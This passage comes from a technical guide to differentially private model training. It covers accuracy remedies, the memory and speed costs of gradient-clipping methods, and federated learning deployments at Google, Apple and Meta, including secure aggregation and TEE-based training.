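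The people for whom a model loses the most accuracy can also be those who most need the protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes a test with coloured digits in which an attacker tries to detect a planted training record. The measured leakage corresponded to an ε of at least 1.15 when the record belonged to a minority group and 0.04 when it belonged to the majority. A model has to rely on individual examples to learn about a rare group, and differential privacy limits how much it can rely on any one of them.

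### Remedies in the order to try them

The first steps below take little effort or improve accuracy the most. Developers should run as many of the trials as they can on similar public data to save privacy budget.

1. Measure the loss properly. Train a well-tuned ordinary model on public data for comparison, test the actual task rather than perplexity alone, and report accuracy for each group that the model will affect.

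2. Start from a pretrained model, if its training data are defensible for the purpose. Nothing else in the image results comes close to this gain. With several public datasets to choose from, learn the mixture privately.

3. Use tight accounting, which costs nothing. An organisation that limits attack risk instead of ε may gain more, like the film-review classifier that went from 52% to 70%.

4. Make the batch much larger and, when training from scratch, the model much smaller than usual. The limit is often hardware.

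5. Choose the learning rate, clipping limit and number of steps with the noise switched on. Settings from ordinary training often work badly.

6. For images, add self-augmentation. At ε of 2 or less without pretraining, try fixed, hand-designed image features first. In the replication study they reached 60.9% at ε = 1, against 56.8% for self-augmentation, but the order reversed at ε = 8.

7. Collect data from more people, above all from groups with low accuracy. Copying a small group's existing records is no substitute, because repeated records weaken the guarantee for the people in them.

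8. If a group still does badly, change the clipping. Adaptive methods can lower the limit as the majority's gradients shrink, which silences the minority. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a floor under the limit and reports significantly better accuracy for the worst-served class. Be careful with separate models for each group. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), separate modelling made synthetic data fairer without noise, but under strict privacy it put the smaller group at a disadvantage because that group had less data to offset the noise.

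9. Try newer techniques one at a time, with enough paired runs to rule out luck.

10. Raise ε last, and check first that it would help. By the scaling laws, going from ε = 4 to ε = 16 lowers the error from 2.81 to 2.15 with 10 million people, but only from 1.23 to 1.22 with a billion. If the model is still too inaccurate at the highest ε the organisation can justify, it should release a few noisy statistics instead of a model.

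## Memory and computing costs

Training a model with DP-SGD takes more memory and time than training it normally. Clipping causes most of the increase, because it requires the length of each example's gradient, and ordinary training does not compute these gradients separately.

### Why clipping needs so much memory

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. For one training example, the layer's input is a table A with a row for each token and d columns. The backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients, produces a second table G with a row for each token and p columns. Each entry in G is the rate at which the error changes with one of the layer's outputs. The example's gradient for this layer is AᵀG, a matrix with d × p numbers.

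Ordinary training needs only the sum of these matrices over the batch. As *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains, the software gets this sum from one large matrix multiplication, which adds up the contributions of all tokens and examples as it goes. The result takes no more memory for 1,000 examples than for one. DP-SGD has to clip before it adds, and nobody can recover the individual lengths from the sum. The naive solution is to store a full gradient for each example. At four bytes per number, this takes:

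| Parameters | One example | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 MB | 1.28 GB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 128 GB |

Ordinary training of the larger model with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 GB for the parameters, one gradient and Adam's two running averages, plus memory for the layers' inputs and outputs. The A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 40 or 80 GB of memory.

The software can process a batch a few examples at a time, adding their clipped gradients to a running total and then discarding them to free memory. This technique, called gradient accumulation, changes neither the noise nor the privacy guarantee. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2024), Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 images on GPUs that held fewer than 300 at a time. A shortage of memory slows training, because GPUs work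 inefficiently on a handful of examples, but it prevents training only when a single example doesn't fit.

### Fast gradient clipping and ghost clipping

Fast gradient clipping, which Lee and Kifer introduced in 2021, avoids storing all the gradients by running the backward pass twice.

1. In the first pass, calculate each example's gradient for one layer, record its squared length and discard the gradient before moving to the next layer.
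2. Add up the squared lengths over all layers and take the square root. This gives the length nᵢ of example i's full gradient.
3. Multiply example i's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by min(1, C/nᵢ), where C is the clipping limit.
4. Run an ordinary backward pass on the sum of the rescaled losses.

Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so step 4 produces exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. Memory now holds the per-example gradients of only one layer at a time, but the method needs a second backward pass.

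Ghost clipping goes further and finds the lengths without calculating the gradients at all. Goodfellow showed in 2015 how this works for simple layers. Suppose the input has a single token, a = (3, 4), and the output gradient is g = (1, 2, 2). The weight gradient consists of the six products 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and its length is √225 = 15. The lengths of a and g are 5 and 3, and multiplying them gives 15 as well. With several tokens, the formula compares every token t with every token s:

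‖AᵀG‖² = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · aₛ)(gₜ · gₛ)

For a sequence of T tokens, this requires two T × T tables of numbers, whatever the size of the layer, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory they need.

*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the extra memory needed with a batch of B examples and L layers of size p × d. The last three columns show the results for one example in the largest linear layer (8,192 × 2,048) of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta.

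| Method | Numbers stored | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | B · L · p · d | 67 MB for each layer | 67 MB for each layer | 67 MB for each layer |
| Fast | B · p · d | 67 MB | 67 MB | 67 MB |
| Ghost | 2 · B · T² | 8 MB | 134 MB | 80 GB |

Ghost clipping uses less memory than fast clipping only when 2T² is smaller than pd, which means sequences shorter than √(pd/2) tokens. The threshold is about 2,900 tokens for this layer and about 720 for the model's smallest linear layers. Ghost clipping also needs on the order of T²(p + d) extra operations per example, compared with T·p·d for fast clipping, so in the largest layer it does more work beyond about 1,640 tokens. Mixed ghost clipping chooses whichever method uses less memory for each layer.

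For images and short texts, ghost clipping uses much less memory than naive clipping. When Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer with 87 million parameters on a 40 GB A100, they could fit 268 images in memory at once with ordinary training, 35 with naive clipping and 257 with ghost clipping.

Book-keeping, a 2023 refinement, removes the second backward pass. It stores the output gradients from the first pass, multiplies those for each example by that example's clipping factor, and computes the clipped sum directly from the results. Storing these gradients reduced the maximum batch size from 257 images to 209. Book-keeping was only slightly faster than ghost clipping in these tests.

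All these shortcuts need a correct length formula for every type of layer. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the shortcuts typically assume the squared length is a sum over separate groups of parameters. Many language models, including Google's VaultGemma, break this assumption because they use one table of weights both to read tokens and to predict them. The table's gradient is a sum of two parts, g₁ + g₂, so its squared length includes an extra term, 2g₁ · g₂. Software that omits this term can underestimate the length and let through gradients up to √2 times as long as the limit, which would make the stated ε wrong. VaultGemma's developers calculated each example's gradient in full, which avoids the problem.

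### FlashDP and per-layer clipping

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Naive clipping writes every example's gradient to main memory, then reads it back once to measure its size and again to clip it. Ghost clipping and book-keeping avoid storing these gradients but repeat part of the calculation. FlashDP splits the gradient into blocks that fit on the chip, where it measures them, clips them and adds noise. Its design combines these operations into one GPU program, or kernel, but the software runs a series of kernels because all blocks must be measured before any can be clipped.

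Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the large version of GPT-2, using batches of four 1,024-token texts. Naive clipping ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. Ghost clipping reached 66% of the speed of ordinary training, book-keeping 70% and FlashDP 84%. FlashDP used no more memory than ordinary training. On Llama-13B, spread over four GPUs, FlashDP reached 90% of ordinary training speed.

FlashDP gets part of this speed from clipping each layer separately, which can be done before the length of the whole gradient is known. But if 100 layers each have the limit C, one example's full gradient can be 10C long, because √100 = 10, so the noise must be scaled to 10C. A developer who enters C into the accounting software will report an ε that is far too small. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which per-layer clipping was as accurate as ordinary clipping, but anyone who switches should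 check this on their own task.

### Random projection and randomised clipping

Even if clipping needed no extra memory, Adam's running averages would still take twice as much memory as the parameters. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents DP-GRAPE, a method that shrinks both the gradients and these averages. During the backward pass, it multiplies each example's gradient for a layer, an m × n matrix, by a random matrix that reduces it to r × n. Clipping, noise addition and Adam's averaging all use the smaller gradients. With m = 1,024 and r = 64, for example, each gradient shrinks to a sixteenth of its size.

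Similar methods for ordinary training project gradients onto the directions in which they vary most. Mulrooney and colleagues found that clipping and noise largely erase this structure, so a random projection loses little by comparison. It also needs less memory, because the software can regenerate the random matrix from a seed instead of storing it.

DP-GRAPE used over 63% less memory than a private version of Adam when pretraining Vision Transformers, and about 70% less when fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-Large (24.4 GB instead of 78.1 GB). Accuracy was similar in both cases. The method also fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters, for which private Adam ran out of memory. Unlike ghost clipping, DP-GRAPE changes the training itself by restricting each update to a random subspace of the parameters, so its accuracy may not match private Adam's on other tasks.

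Ullah and colleagues propose randomised clipping for long texts. The method estimates each gradient's length instead of calculating it. The software multiplies G by a random matrix with k columns, then multiplies the result by Aᵀ and measures its length. This requires storing an extra B·k·T + p·k numbers, so the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. With k = 32 and 4,096 tokens, one example in Llama's largest layer needs about 1.6 MB, compared with 67 MB for fast clipping and 134 MB for ghost clipping.

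An estimate that is too low lets a gradient exceed the limit, so the method needs slightly more noise and its own accounting. At ε = 2 on a news classification task, the required noise multiplier was 3.16 with k = 8 (88.0% accuracy), 1.82 with k = 32 (95.1%) and 1.76 with k = 512 (95.4%). With k = 32, peak memory in Llama's linear layers was 15% to 40% lower than with fast clipping. Ullah and colleagues measured each layer separately, so the saving for a whole training run may differ. The remaining memory mostly holds inputs and output gradients, which ordinary training needs too.

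### How much slower private training is

In their replication study of private image classifiers, Bao and Bindschaedler cite earlier work that found DP-SGD 10 to 30 times slower than ordinary training per epoch (one pass through the data). But in their own tests on an A100 GPU, private training took 8.5 times as long as ordinary training for an image classifier trained from scratch, and 1.5 times as long for fine-tuning a Vision Transformer.

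Newer measurements also vary widely with the software and the type of model. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's library of that name with Opacus, the standard library for private training in PyTorch, on a consumer GPU with 12 GB of memory. Each row of the table compares private training with ordinary training in the framework named in the last column.

| Test | Model | Slowdown | Compared with |
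|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues | Vision Transformers, 6 to 631 million parameters | 2.6 to 3.2 times | PyTorch |
| Opacus, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues | ResNets (convolutional image models), 24 to 929 million | 4 to 8 times | PyTorch |
| Opacus, McKenna and colleagues | Convolutional networks, 1 to 100 million | 6 to 11 times | PyTorch |
| Opacus, McKenna and colleagues | Transformers, 1 and 10 million | 1.6 times | PyTorch |
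| JAX-Privacy, McKenna and colleagues | Convolutional networks, 1 to 100 million | 2.0 to 2.4 times | JAX |
| JAX-Privacy, McKenna and colleagues | Transformers, 1 to 100 million | 1.3 to 1.6 times | JAX |

A slowdown of about ten times is still realistic for convolutional networks with naive clipping in PyTorch. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, a factor of 1.2 to 3 is a better estimate. The JAX-Privacy library calculates full per-example gradients but lets the developer choose how many to process in parallel, so it needs no special formula for each layer.

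Ghost clipping can be slower than an up-to-date naive implementation. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that efficient clipping roughly halved the slowdown from private training, but in Bao and Bindschaedler's fine-tuning test, mixed ghost clipping took 1.2 times as long as the current version of Opacus. Some published speeds are also too favourable because the developers used fixed-size batches, which don't match the usual privacy accounting. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' JAX implementation, which uses correct random sampling, was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch.

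Techniques that improve accuracy can add far more computing time than clipping does. In the replication study, self-augmentation of images took 11 times as long as plain DP-SGD and 94 times as long as ordinary training. Training fewer parameters takes less time. Fine-tuning only the first and last layers took less than half as long as ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Fine-tuning the last layer alone was the only strategy that did reasonably well on all six of the study's image datasets, though it was not always the most accurate.

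Lower numerical precision can also speed up private training. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, a reduced-precision format called TF32 had almost no effect on accuracy but saved no memory. They warn that coarser rounding may make it easier to exploit the gaps that computer arithmetic leaves in the noise.

### Several GPUs and very large batches

Private training can be split efficiently among GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. With 80 GPUs, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues reached 69% of the ideal speed for private training and 53% for ordinary training. Private training spends longer calculating between updates, so the network connecting the GPUs slows it less.

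Differentially private training is harder when a model is too large for one GPU. Ordinary training often uses a PyTorch tool called FSDP, which splits the parameters, gradients and optimiser data among GPUs. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that FSDP is incompatible with per-example clipping, so every GPU must hold a full copy of all three. A three-billion-parameter model then needed more than 80 GB per GPU. At four bytes per number, the parameters, one gradient and Adam's averages take 48 GB, and each example's gradient adds 12 GB. This is a limit of the software rather than of differential privacy. McKenna and colleagues report that Google has used JAX-Privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

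Private training also needs very large batches to reduce the noise in each update. *VaultGemma* describes training a model with one billion parameters on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Each chip held a full copy of the model and processed four sequences in parallel. At four bytes per number, their gradients take 16 GB. Each chip repeated this process 64 times before each update, so together the chips processed up to 524,288 sequences per update.

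The same batch would have needed 131,072 chips without accumulation, or 131,072 rounds on a single chip for each of the 100,000 updates. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computing power for larger batches.

The total noise added to a batch must match the intended amount, however the software divides the work. VaultGemma's software added noise in each of the 64 rounds. Because variances add up, 64 equal draws each need only an eighth of the standard deviation intended for the whole batch.

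Slowdown figures compare the time per example or per epoch, so they leave out the extra time that larger batches require. If private training takes 1.5 times as long per example and processes ten times as many examples, it takes 15 times as long overall. Efficient clipping reduces only the time per example. A developer with one GPU can use a batch of 500,000 through gradient accumulation, but may wait months for a result that a cluster would produce in days.

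### Choosing a method

The first thing to calculate is how many examples fit with naive clipping:

examples at a time ≈ free memory / (4 bytes × trainable parameters)

The memory available for per-example gradients is what remains after loading the model, the optimiser's data and the layers' inputs and outputs. Gradients are stored only for the parameters being trained, so a one-billion-parameter model with 10 million trainable parameters needs 40 MB per example, instead of the 4 GB needed if every parameter were trained.

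| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| At least a few dozen examples fit | Naive clipping in a maintained library, with accumulation |
| Fewer fit, and sequences are shorter than √(pd/2) tokens in most layers | Ghost clipping, or book-keeping if there is memory to spare |
| Fewer fit, and sequences are longer than that | Fast or mixed ghost clipping; randomised clipping if the developer can also run its accounting |
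| A convolutional network is too slow in PyTorch | JAX-Privacy, or mixed ghost clipping if it supports every layer |
| The optimiser's data take up too much memory | Fine-tuning fewer parameters; DP-GRAPE for pretraining or when that is not accurate enough |
| The model doesn't fit on one GPU | JAX-Privacy with the model split across machines, or FlashDP with noise calibrated for per-layer clipping |

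When two methods fit in memory, a short trial on dummy data will show which is faster. The trial doesn't have to process as many examples at once as memory allows, because Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that speed levels off well before memory is full. If the methods are about equally fast, the simpler one is safer, because mistakes in clipping or noise are hard to notice. McKenna and colleagues warn that such a mistake usually doesn't cause a crash, and that the model trains smoothly and becomes more accurate because it is no longer private.

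## Training on phones and smaller devices

In the original form of federated learning, each phone downloads a shared model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes from many phones. The raw data stay on the phone, but the changes can reveal them, so somebody still has to add noise. Who adds it affects both the model's accuracy and whom the phone's owner has to trust.

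### Three places to add the noise

Suppose a company wants to know what share of a million phone users have a certain health condition, and sets ε = 1.

If each phone adds its own noise, it can use randomised response and give the true answer with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%. After the company corrects for the false answers, the standard deviation of the estimated share is

√(0.731 × 0.269 / 1,000,000) / (2 × 0.731 − 1) ≈ 0.00096

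or about 0.1 percentage points, which is 960 people. If a trusted server collects the true answers and adds Laplace noise to the count, the standard deviation is 1.4 people, or 0.00014 percentage points. The local error in a count grows with the square root of the number of people, while the server's error stays the same. Local noise would need about 460 billion people to estimate the share as precisely as the server does with a million.

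An error of 960 people hardly matters if 50,000 users have the condition, but it would hide a condition that affects only 500. Capano and colleagues describe a real case in which Google's system with local noise missed a signal common to a million users, despite collecting billions of reports.

In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a tiny amount of noise to its answer, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the total. The count needs noise with a variance of 2, so each of a million phones can contribute a variance of 0.000002. That much noise hides almost nothing in a single answer, but the total is as noisy as the trusted server's result. If a tenth of the phones drop out, a tenth of the variance is lost, so each phone has to add a little extra noise.

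| Who adds the noise | What the server sees | Error among a million people at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each phone alone | One randomised answer per person | 960 people |
| The phones jointly | The noisy total | About 1.4 people, plus a margin for dropouts |
| The server | Every true answer | 1.4 people |

Joint noise matches server noise for sums, but Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that this fails for some harder problems. They also note that a phone can contribute only what it can compute.

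### How secure aggregation works

In the simplest version, every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the total. All sums wrap around at a fixed limit, such as 100, so that a masked number looks random.

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 20.

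- A sends 3 + 40 + 75 = 118, which wraps to 18.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 20 = −15, which wraps to 85.
- C sends 4 − 75 − 20 = −91, which wraps to 9.

The server adds 18, 85 and 9 to get 112, which wraps to 12, the correct total. None of the three messages reveals anything about its sender's value.

If a phone loses its connection halfway, some masks don't cancel, so real protocols need extra rounds of messages to recover. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say this complexity has limited the method's use, because phones have to stay online for long periods. The masks also work only with whole numbers, so each phone must round its update. Rounding can increase the update's length, which then requires more noise.

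*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes Google's first deployment of joint noise, for an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Twelve bits per parameter were enough to match the accuracy of server noise. The formal guarantee was weak, with an ε "in the hundreds", although memorisation fell by more than half in Google's tests. A later review by Google researchers, *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), explains why the system could not give a stronger guarantee. The best algorithms need either random sampling of phones, which is hard to arrange securely, or noise that depends on earlier rounds, which is hard to divide among phones that join and drop out.

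Joint noise also protects users only if the server follows the protocol. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server could tamper with the key exchange or add fake phones that contribute no noise.

Phones can use stronger cryptography to check the server's work, but this requires them to do more computation. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) presents Aero, a research system in which phones encrypt their updates, prove that they computed them correctly and help to verify the sum. At ε of about 5, models trained with Aero were nearly as accurate as those trained with ordinary federated learning, for models with tens of thousands to a few million parameters. Capano and colleagues found that doing all of the training on encrypted data can take 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

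### A federated round with a user-level guarantee

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. These models suggest the next word and rank candidate words as someone types. They have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, or roughly 10 to 26 MB at four bytes per parameter.

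1. The server waits for phones that are charging and on an unmetered network, and sends the current model to at least 6,500 of them.
2. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing in the ordinary way, in several small steps.
3. The phone subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference, Δ, is its update.
4. The phone clips the whole update to length C. For the British English model, C was 5.
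5. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise scaled to C, divides by the number of phones and changes the model accordingly.

A phone sends its whole contribution to a round as one vector, so clipping that vector once is enough for the guarantee to cover all the data on the phone. The phone doesn't need to compute a separate gradient for each example, which is the main source of extra memory use in DP-SGD. Clipping takes a few operations per parameter, while training on a thousand words takes thousands of operations per parameter. Because the server adds the noise, differential privacy adds almost no computation or memory use on the phone beyond what federated learning already requires.

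Training on a phone takes memory for the model and for intermediate results, and the phone has to download and upload several megabytes. The server can't proceed until enough phones finish, so fast phones wait for slow ones. *Federated Learning in Practice* reports that, at scale, every waiting point needs a time limit. Some computations miss the limit and fail even in normal operation, which makes it hard for engineers to tell real faults from routine ones.

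### Correlated noise instead of random sampling

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from random sampling, but Google can't sample phones at random. A phone takes part when its owner plugs it in, so the number of available phones varies with the time of day. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) gives a privacy guarantee without random sampling by correlating the noise across rounds.

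The algorithm exploits the fact that the model depends on the running total of all updates. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, that total contains 1,023 separate draws of noise after 1,023 rounds. Tree aggregation, the original form of DP-FTRL, adds noise to blocks of rounds instead. After seven rounds, for example, the server combines a noisy total for rounds 1 to 4, another for rounds 5 and 6, and another for round 7, so the result contains three draws instead of seven.

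Each update now enters several blocks, so each block needs more noise. In a run of 1,024 rounds, an update enters 11 blocks, of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. If a phone takes part once, its total influence has length C√11, so the noise variance on each block must be 11 times that of a single fresh draw. A running total combines at most 10 blocks, so its noise variance is at most 110 times that of a fresh draw. With independent noise it would be 1,023 times, so the blocks cut the standard deviation to about a third.

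Tree aggregation is simple but adds more noise than necessary. Matrix factorisation calculates a better pattern of noise correlations for a particular run. However, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) points out that it needs a lot of memory and requires settings that are hard to estimate in advance. The paper's Buffered Linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism is nearly as accurate as matrix factorisation and about as easy to use as tree aggregation.

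The amount of noise needed depends largely on how often one phone can take part. If a phone contributes twice to the same block, its influence on that block can double, and the privacy loss ρ from the block can quadruple. Google therefore sets a timer on each phone that keeps it out of training for one to six days after it contributes. The accounting uses the most rounds any phone joined and the fewest rounds between two contributions from the same phone.

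A small population makes both numbers worse. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, every phone has been used once after about 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds would use some phones about 20 times.

### Google's keyboard models

The table shows three of Google's next-word models. All used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. Xu and colleagues report ρ, and the last column converts it to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

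| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds joined by one phone | Fewest rounds between | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 13.7 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 6.2 |

The Brazilian model trained for almost seven times as many rounds as the one for Portugal, but its users have a much stronger privacy guarantee because there are 20 times as many of them. Google's earlier model for Spain had a ρ of 0.81. Lengthening the timer from one day to six helped to reduce ρ to 0.35 in the new model, which was also slightly more accurate.

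By 2024, Google had launched more than thirty keyboard language models with formal privacy guarantees. According to *Federated Learning in Practice*, their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at the low end and about 880,000 at the high end, which is far too large to protect a trait with few possible values.

Each figure covers one model, but a British phone may have helped to train both the next-word model (ρ = 0.48) and the model that ranks candidates (ρ = 0.89). Together, the ρ values add up to 1.37, which corresponds to an ε of about 11.5. Xu and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning, and assume the server actually adds the noise. For two models, they added secure aggregation, which let the server see only totals but made training notably slower.

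The Indian English and Brazilian models were about as accurate as the non-private neural networks they replaced, or slightly more so. In several European countries, where the private models replaced a simpler kind of model, users picked the suggested words 3% to 8% more often.

Google researchers wrote in 2024 that phones' computing power and memory had become "the main bottleneck" for training larger models. They put the practical limit at 10 to 20 million parameters, and said that models with billions of parameters remained impractical even if the phones trained only a small part of them.

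### Apple's and Meta's systems

Apple has used federated learning with differential privacy to train a model that chooses which app should respond to a voice assistant request, such as a request to play music. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) first simulated the training on about 788,000 stored examples at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 simulated phones per round, the model chose the right app 85.2% of the time, close to the 85.6% for a model trained without privacy. With 1,000 phones per round, accuracy fell to 83%. The smaller run also used only a tenth as much data, so the noise added for privacy was not the only cause of the drop.

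Real phones then trained the model, adding noise and encrypting their updates before sending them. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6% less often with the new model. Ji and colleagues credit the gain mainly to fresher data, because the old model had learned from habits that users had since changed. In the simulations, updating only the top layer of an existing model worked better than updating all of it. It also reduced the data each phone had to send.

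Capano and colleagues mention a second Apple system, which combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to identify which scenes people often photograph. Apple uses the results to create personalised "Memories" in its photo app.

Meta's system, Papaya, reduces the waiting by letting phones train at their own pace and upload their updates when they finish. The server weights each update when adding it to the model. It combines the updates inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas that hide data from the operator.

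### Training on encrypted uploads

In 2026, Google moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which builds on the one that counts topics in Recorder transcripts.

As in that system, the phone encrypts its data, and a key service releases the keys only to approved programs in TEEs. Here the approved program is the complete training code, which must appear in a public log before the phone uploads anything. The phone sends its training examples once. One TEE then runs the program and shares the work with other TEEs. They compute the updates, clip them and add noise, and only the noisy model leaves the TEEs.

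All the uploads are available before training starts, so the program can plan when to use each one. It spaces repeat uses of the same upload as far apart as possible and calculates the best noise pattern for that schedule. With 10 million uploads and 6,500 per round, for example, no upload is used more than once in the first 1,538 rounds. The next round has to reuse some uploads, and the required noise jumps. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before such a jump.

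The two systems were compared on Gboard models. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training under the old system, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available often or at unpopular hours. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

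| | Phones train the model | Server TEEs train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: most rounds joined by one phone | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Live test: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Live test: ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | about 7.5 | about 4.1 |
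| Live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, each group had 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed level with the existing English model. For a fair comparison, Google adjusted the old model's ρ to the same type of noise. The new ρ is a third of the old one, but ε falls by less than half because it grows roughly with the square root of ρ. The limit on one phone's influence, e^ε, falls from a factor of about 1,800 to about 60. The simpler conversion formula for zCDP gives an ε of 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one.

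The 0.215 figure comes from the best of the new models in the test, so it may make the new system look slightly better than it is. But most of the gain comes from the longer spacing between contributions, which results from the design rather than chance.

Google has so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, a size that phones could already train. Daly and colleagues say that training much larger models efficiently may require TEEs with graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

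### Objections to moving the data

In 2019, Google's researchers defined federated learning partly by the rule that raw data are "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Their 2024 definition dropped that rule, and training examples now leave the phone. The new definition instead requires that people control their data and the programs that may use them. The change is defensible, since the old system's updates could also reveal private data and nobody outside Google could check what the server did with them. But users who agreed to training because their data would stay on the phone did not agree to this, so a company that makes the switch should ask them again.

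The new design also moves trust from Google's staff to AMD and Intel, which make the protected processors. Outsiders can now read the training program in the public log and confirm that it clips and adds noise, which was impossible before. This check is useful only if competent people do it. The decryption keys expire, for example after 30 days, but Google describes this limit as "best-effort".

The side channels that affect the Recorder system are a problem here too. Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google report several in the company's platform that an insider could use to get around the privacy guarantee. They have so far fixed only part of the problem, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels.

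They respond by combining both kinds of protection. In a system for Android's safety features, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can decrypt only the noisy total, even inside a TEE. A hardware flaw would therefore not expose anyone's individual data. The method handles sums rather than arbitrary programs, so it can't replace the new training system. If a company used it to train a model, the phones would have to compute the updates themselves again.

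The new system is probably better for most people because it has a smaller ε, uses a verifiable program and gives the phone less work to do. The old system with secure aggregation has one advantage for someone who fears a government or an insider with access to the servers, because the server never holds the raw data in any form.

### What private training costs on small hardware

Measurements of private training on wearables, sensors and single-board computers are scarce. Many studies of "edge" devices train the model on other hardware. *PrivEdge*, a system for detecting electricity theft, ran its training experiments offline and used a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, only to run the finished model. Other studies train on the device but without the noise that differential privacy requires.

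The available figures for the extra time under differential privacy vary widely.

- *QA-HFL* (2025), a study of image recognition on mobile devices, reports that clipping and noise added 11% to the computing work on low-end devices and 24% on high-end ones. Accuracy was 31% with all the privacy measures on, and 52% without the one that protects the image features.
- *FedMamba-IoMT*, which detects attacks on networks of medical devices, reports 16% more training time at ε = 8 and 32% more at ε = 1. Drawing larger noise doesn't take longer than drawing smaller noise, so the difference must come from something else that changed with ε.
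- *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) compares DP-SGD with simply removing revealing features from home network data, which gives no formal guarantee. Each DP-SGD round took about 3.4 times as long. The test used a single thread of a server processor, which is still much faster than a typical home sensor.

*DART* (2025) measured ordinary training on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with its own graphics processor and 8 GB of memory. Training a standard image classifier on a batch of 64 tiny pictures took 0.39 seconds and 1.43 joules. At that rate, three passes over 1,000 pictures would take about 18 seconds and 67 joules. If DP-SGD made this 3.4 times slower and used energy in proportion, it would take about a minute and 230 joules. A phone battery holds around 50,000 joules, so a device of this class can easily do this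 work while charging. User-level clipping would add almost no time or energy to ordinary training.

Single-board computers can also handle training. In *Policy-Based Federated Learning* (2020), a Raspberry Pi 4 took about 340 seconds for an image task and 200 seconds for a model of user behaviour. Training used almost all of its processor capacity but less than 10 MB of extra memory on average. *Dataset of round-level federated learning and layer-2 blockchain overhead* describes ten such boards that trained for over nine hours without overheating. Neither study separately measures the overhead of differential privacy.

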